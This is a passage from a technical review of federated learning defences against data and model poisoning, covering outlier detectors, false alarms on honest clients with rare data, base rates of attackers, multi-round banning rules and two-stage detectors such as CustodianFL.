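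Group testing is a compromise between testing every client and testing only the overall average. For example, the server can arrange 100 clients in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, then use secure aggregation separately for each row and column to get 20 average models to test. If one client is malicious, the averages for its row and column perform badly, and the server can identify the client where they cross without seeing its model.

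This stops working when there are many attackers. Two attackers in different rows and columns make two rows and two columns fail, and these cross at four clients, two of them honest. With 25 attackers placed at random, a row of ten has about a 5% chance of containing no attackers, so almost every row and column fails and almost every client is a suspect. Smaller groups would help, but they reveal more about each member. Averaging with nine other clients also makes the attack weaker than it is in the attacker's own model. The server also needs a way to ensure that a client submits the same update to its row and its column.

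FLShield's representative models also combine updates from several clients, but the server groups the clients by similarity instead of at random. If attackers end up together, their group contains few honest clients, so the malicious updates are less diluted. However, the server has to compare individual updates to form the groups, which secure aggregation does not allow.

Kabir and colleagues therefore propose secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result without either seeing the inputs. A client could, for example, split a weight of 0.70 into 5.31 and −4.61 and give one number to each party. Neither number alone reveals the weight. Each party adds up the numbers it receives from many clients, and the two parties combine only their totals. They can also compare updates or test a model this way, although multiplications and the non-linear steps in a neural network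 require extra messages between them. The protection fails if the two parties share the individual numbers.

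## False alarms on honest clients and attacks that leave the metrics normal

Outlier detectors flag unusual clients, so they can flag honest clients with unusual data and miss malicious clients whose carefully crafted updates look ordinary. According to Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), both errors are common when clients hold different mixes of classes.

### Clients with missing classes

Suppose an honest client has only the digits 0 to 6 and evaluates its own model on them. Its recall for 7, 8 and 9 is undefined. Its precision for each of these digits is also undefined, unless the model wrongly predicts that digit, in which case the precision is 0. By default, scikit-learn's metric functions replace 0/0 with 0 and issue a warning. If the client's program ignores the warning, the detector receives nine zeros, three for each missing digit, even if the model classified every image correctly.

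The table compares this honest client with a targeted attacker that has all ten digits, relabels every 3 as a 4 and learns the false labels perfectly. The server's data contain 100 images of each digit. The honest client's model has completely forgotten the digits missing from its own data.

| Client | Zeros in the self-reported metrics | Digits with zero recall on the server's data | Accuracy on the server's data |
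|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, without 7, 8 and 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Malicious, relabels 3 as 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |

The honest client looks worse on every measure. A real client starts each round from the global model and only partly forgets the missing digits. It can still look worse than an attacker whose model has only partly learned the false labels.

When clients report their own metrics, they can leave undefined entries blank, as FLShield's validators do. The server then compares each metric only among clients that have the class. If each of 100 clients holds seven digits chosen at random, about 70 have any given digit, which is enough for a comparison. Grouping clients by their exact set of digits would not work, because there are 120 possible sets of seven digits and most groups would have one client or none.

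Comparing clients class by class has drawbacks. Robust covariance and the one-class SVM need complete vectors, so the server has to estimate any missing values or test each class separately. Clients also have to reveal which classes they hold, which may be private.

Detectors that use model weights have the same difficulty. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may alternate between groups of honest clients with different classes, or mistake an attack that lies between them for the honest consensus.

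### Small data sets and faulty sensors

Suppose every honest model recognises 95% of the images of each digit. A client that tests its model on ten images of the digit 4 has a 9% chance of getting two or more wrong, which gives a recall of 0.80 or lower. With ten images of every digit, the chance that recall is 0.80 or lower for at least one digit is 59%. With 100 images of every digit, that chance is about one in a million.

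The server can allow for this by dividing each deviation by its standard error, $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, where $r$ is the expected recall and $n$ is the number of images. If the expected recall is 0.95, a recall of 0.80 is 2.2 standard errors too low for a client with ten images and 6.9 for a client with 100, but a fixed cutoff on recall would treat both clients the same.

A faulty sensor is harder to allow for, because it actually makes a client's data worse. Licciardi and colleagues simulated malicious clients by adding noise or blur to images, and an honest client with a dirty lens could produce similar images. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that detectors can't distinguish untargeted attacks from accidental failures. It may be right to leave the client out of the average in either case, but metrics alone don't justify accusing its owner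 of an attack.

### What it costs to exclude honest clients

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) measured how often two aggregation rules excluded honest clients with rare data. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 clients, ten honest clients had correctly labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10. An attacker had similar photographs with false labels. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum selected their updates much less often than those of other clients, and only when several of these honest clients were in the same round.

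Another test had 90 clients with similar data, one of which also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected this client for being too different, and the global model did poorly on that airline's planes. Without a defence, the model did better on these planes but also learned the attacker's backdoor.

A metric-based detector might well have kept that client. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test images include no such planes, so the extra photographs should have little effect on the client's metrics. For the same reason, the detector could miss an attacker that mislabels such photographs.

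Overall accuracy can hide this kind of loss. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and 86.2% with Multi-Krum, so leaving out some clients lowered overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. With Krum, which keeps only one update per round, accuracy was 46.9%.

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which training undervalues or excludes clients with rare data and so marginalises them further. If a metric detector leads the server to exclude the few clients that have a rare class, the global model could get worse at that class. Those clients would then start the next round with a higher loss and look even more unusual to the detector.

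In *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, Domingo-Ferrer, Khandpur Singh and Blanco-Justicia tried to detect poisoning without excluding minority clients. On three data sets, their approach produced more accurate models than state-of-the-art detection methods. This suggests that protecting unusual clients need not reduce accuracy, although accuracy is only indirect evidence of which clients were excluded.

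A simpler remedy, used by FL-LTD, is to reduce a flagged client's weight instead of excluding the client. A client flagged by mistake then keeps some influence, although the model learns more slowly from its data.

An attacker can offset a low weight by magnifying its update, so the server also needs to limit the size of updates. Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a fixed threshold to that length. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, it matched plain averaging's accuracy of 86.6%. But it works poorly with fairness-aware training, in which clients with a high loss send larger updates on purpose. Sun and colleagues observe that a filter based on size then suppresses the clients this training is meant to help.

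### When most flagged clients are honest

Consider a detector with a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Its accuracy is 0.97 whatever the share of attackers, which matches the figure that Mapakshi and colleagues report for the one-class SVM, although other combinations of rates would match it too. If a share $a$ of clients is malicious, the share of flagged clients that are malicious is

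$$\frac{0.97a}{0.97a + 0.03(1-a)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 clients.

| Share of clients that are malicious | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,425 | 225 | 92% |
| 5% | 485 | 285 | 63% |
| 1% | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 300 | 0.3% |

When 25% of clients are attackers, the server can act on almost every flag. When 1% are, three out of four flagged clients are honest. For 90% of flagged clients to be malicious at that share, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A one-round experiment with 75 honest clients cannot measure a rate that low, because it would produce less than one false alarm in ten rounds.

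Measured detection rates can be much lower than 97%. *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) tested a detector based on how far a client's accuracy deviates from the average. For random label poisoning, the detector caught 16 of 32 poisoned submissions and flagged 3 of 128 honest ones, so 84% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of submissions were poisoned and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, 18% of its flags would be correct.

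### What share of attackers is realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many attackers. Studies of attacks assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and studies of defences up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% a practical share for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, that would still mean about a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning.

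Their results for plain averaging at these shares are:

| Data set | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This seems fair for data poisoning, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points on two of the three data sets. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with existing robust methods, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings.

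Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object to another common assumption, that a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. They calculate that if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious to give a 99% chance of at least four attackers in a round. In their tests under more practical conditions, attacks became less stable, and several that had looked strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

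*Fake or Compromised?* provides a counterargument by distinguishing between hacking existing clients and registering fake ones. It estimates that in a system with 3,400 clients, reaching a 5% share of malicious clients would cost $17,000 by hacking but $179 with fake clients. A 30% share of fake clients would cost $1,458, and in one test with norm-bounding, a share that size lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. At the same prices, a 5% share of fake clients would cost about $53 million in a system with a billion clients. High shares are therefore plausible in small systems that anyone can join, but much less plausible for a keyboard app.

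Federations of hospitals or banks have at most about a hundred members, which are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk there. But in a federation of ten hospitals, a single compromised hospital already makes up 10% of the clients.

The 25% share of attackers in the MNIST experiment by Mapakshi and colleagues thus severely tests how well a model withstands attacks, but it makes the detector's false alarms look less serious than they would be with fewer attackers. If a server picks 100 clients per round from a large population with 0.1% attackers, about 90% of rounds contain no attacker. The detector, which catches 97% of attackers and wrongly flags 3% of honest clients, would then flag about 30 honest clients for every attacker it catches.

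Few operators seem to use such defences so far. Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no built-in defence against poisoning.

### Errors over many rounds

If the detector's errors are independent from round to round, the chance that it flags an honest client at least once in ten rounds is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

A server that bans clients after one flag would lose a quarter of its honest clients in ten rounds and 95% of them in 100. Dou and colleagues also warn that permanent removal can exclude honest clients.

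The server can ban fewer honest clients if it tracks flags across rounds and waits for several before banning a client. If it bans a client only after three flags in ten rounds, an honest client has a 0.28% chance of being banned, while a client that attacks in every round is almost certain to be banned. If 1% of clients are attackers, nearly four in five banned clients would be malicious, compared with one in four clients flagged in a single round.

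But errors are unlikely to be independent. A client without any sevens in its data has none in the next round either, so the detector may flag it every time. In the extreme case, the detector flags the same 3% of honest clients in all ten rounds, and waiting for three flags protects none of them. The total number of lost contributions is the same as with independent errors, but a few clients lose all of theirs, so the model may never learn from their data.

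A ban can also make the detection figures look better, as it did for the 2022 accuracy-based detector. Against an attack called lazy poisoning, the detector caught 6 of 32 poisoned submissions and missed 26. With a blacklist, it still caught only 6 but missed none, presumably because the blacklist stopped the other 26 from being sent or counted. The number of honest submissions stayed at 128 despite three false alarms, so the test does not show how much the blacklist would harm an honest client that it shut out.

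### Attacks that the metrics do not measure

Backdoors are the clearest example of attacks that leave the metrics normal, and testing the model on more ordinary data does not help detect them. BaFFLe detected backdoors from their side effects on the model's other errors, but those side effects can be too small to notice.

*Fairis* discusses attackers who make a model unfair while keeping its accuracy within a small margin of normal. Suppose the test data contain 900 people from one group and 100 from another. An honest model is right for 90% of each group. A poisoned model is right for 93% of the first group and 63% of the second, so its overall accuracy is

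$$0.9 \times 0.93 + 0.1 \times 0.63 = 0.90$$

Class-wise precision and recall can also stay the same if the extra errors are spread suitably across the classes. Calculating accuracy separately for each group does reveal the attack. *Fairis* argues that a defence has to measure the property under attack, and its server weights clients by a fairness score. The server then needs to know in advance which groups matter and to have data that identify them. Each additional metric also makes an honest client more likely to look unusual.

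Some attackers know how the detector works and keep their contributions within its limits, which usually also limits the damage they can do to overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed their attacks to get past particular robust rules, but the attacks had little effect when 1% of clients were malicious. SafeFL and FLShield also held up fairly well in tests against attackers who knew the defence. However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a targeted attack, because with ten equally common classes, a loss of one percentage point overall can mean a loss of ten points in one class.

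### Attacks in only some rounds

A detector that scores each round separately can catch an attacker whenever it attacks, but it ignores the client's earlier rounds. Requiring several flags before a ban takes those rounds into account but misses short attacks. Under the rule of three flags in ten rounds, a client that attacks in three rounds has a 93% chance of being banned, while one that attacks in two has a chance of about 20%. The rule should therefore apply only to bans. The server still has to exclude or down-weight a client in any round in which it is flagged, particularly near the end of training, when poisoning does the most lasting harm.

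A server can also use memory to compare each client with its own past. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) introduced attestedFL, which monitors each client's training history and removes unreliable clients. One of its tests measures the error of a client's model on the server's validation data in each round. If the error does not fall over time, the server considers the client unreliable. A client with rare data can pass this test if its error falls, even if it is always higher than other clients' errors.

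In the first rounds, the server has little history by which to judge clients. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) tests whether the server should wait before removing any of them, using ten clients and three attack patterns. The table shows the global model's accuracy on MNIST after 58 rounds, with some values calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

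| Attack pattern | No detection | Detection from round 0 | Detection from round 10 | Detection from round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Honest at first, then malicious | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Switching at random | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Starting detection in round 10 gave the best result for every attack pattern. Against clients that attacked in every round, immediate detection was worse than no detection, possibly because removing honest clients increases the attackers' share of the average. The method worked badly against clients that switched between honest and malicious behaviour.

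The exact figures are doubtful, however. The attackers supposedly sent random values with a standard deviation of two million. Plain averaging of the updates should then leave the model guessing, yet accuracy without detection was 0.75 and 0.89 for two of the patterns. Either the attack must have been milder than described, or the server must have combined the updates differently.

Al Mallah and colleagues also argue that missing an attacker is worse than removing an honest client, and they score their detector with a measure that weights the detection rate more than precision. That makes sense in their experiment, where every client had a copy of the same training data and any honest client could be replaced, but not when clients have rare data.

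### Acting only when an attack is suspected

Most rounds in a real system may contain no attacker, so a server can first check whether anything is wrong and look for clients to remove only if something is. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage detector of this kind, which is called CustodianFL in a version published at a security workshop in February 2026. The detector uses model weights, but the same two stages could work with metrics.

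In the first stage, the server compares each client's model with the previous global model and with the client's own earlier model. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If any similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, the second stage begins. The server calculates each model's distance from the previous global model and removes every client whose distance is greater than

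$$\mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average distance in that round, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\lambda$ a number chosen beforehand.

The paper calls this the "3σ rule", but its experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$. With ten clients, a cutoff of three standard deviations could never flag anyone, because no value in a group of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the average. If four of the ten are equally extreme attackers, each is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average.

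This low cutoff is likely to flag many honest clients only when no attack is under way. During an attack, extreme attackers raise the average, so honest clients end up well below the cutoff. In one test with 40% malicious clients, the second stage caught every attacker and flagged no honest clients. In a round without attackers, about 31% of honest clients would be above the cutoff if the distances follow a normal distribution. The first stage is meant to prevent these false alarms.

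In tests with four malicious clients out of ten, the first stage was right in at least 93% of cases with $\gamma = 0.5$. If it also raised false alarms in 7% of clean rounds, the server would lose about 2% of honest contributions ($0.07 \times 0.31$), averaged over all clean rounds, compared with 31% if the second stage were always on.

More clients make false alarms more likely, because a single low similarity starts the second stage. If each honest client has an independent 3% chance of falling below the threshold, the second stage starts in 26% of clean rounds with ten clients and in 95% with 100. A client with rare data could trigger it in every round it joins. A server with many clients would therefore need a much stricter threshold, or a first stage that tests the global model as a whole, as BaFFLe does.

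Attackers who know the method also know the previous global model, since the server sends it to every client, so Han and colleagues replace that model with a reference built from the half of the current models that Multi-Krum selects. In tests with 40% malicious clients, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. But Multi-Krum may leave out honest clients with unusual data, and they will then be farther from the reference.

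CustodianFL also gives clients a cryptographic proof that the server ran the detector correctly, without revealing the other clients' models. An excluded client can use the proof to check whether the server followed the stated rule, but not whether the exclusion was justified.
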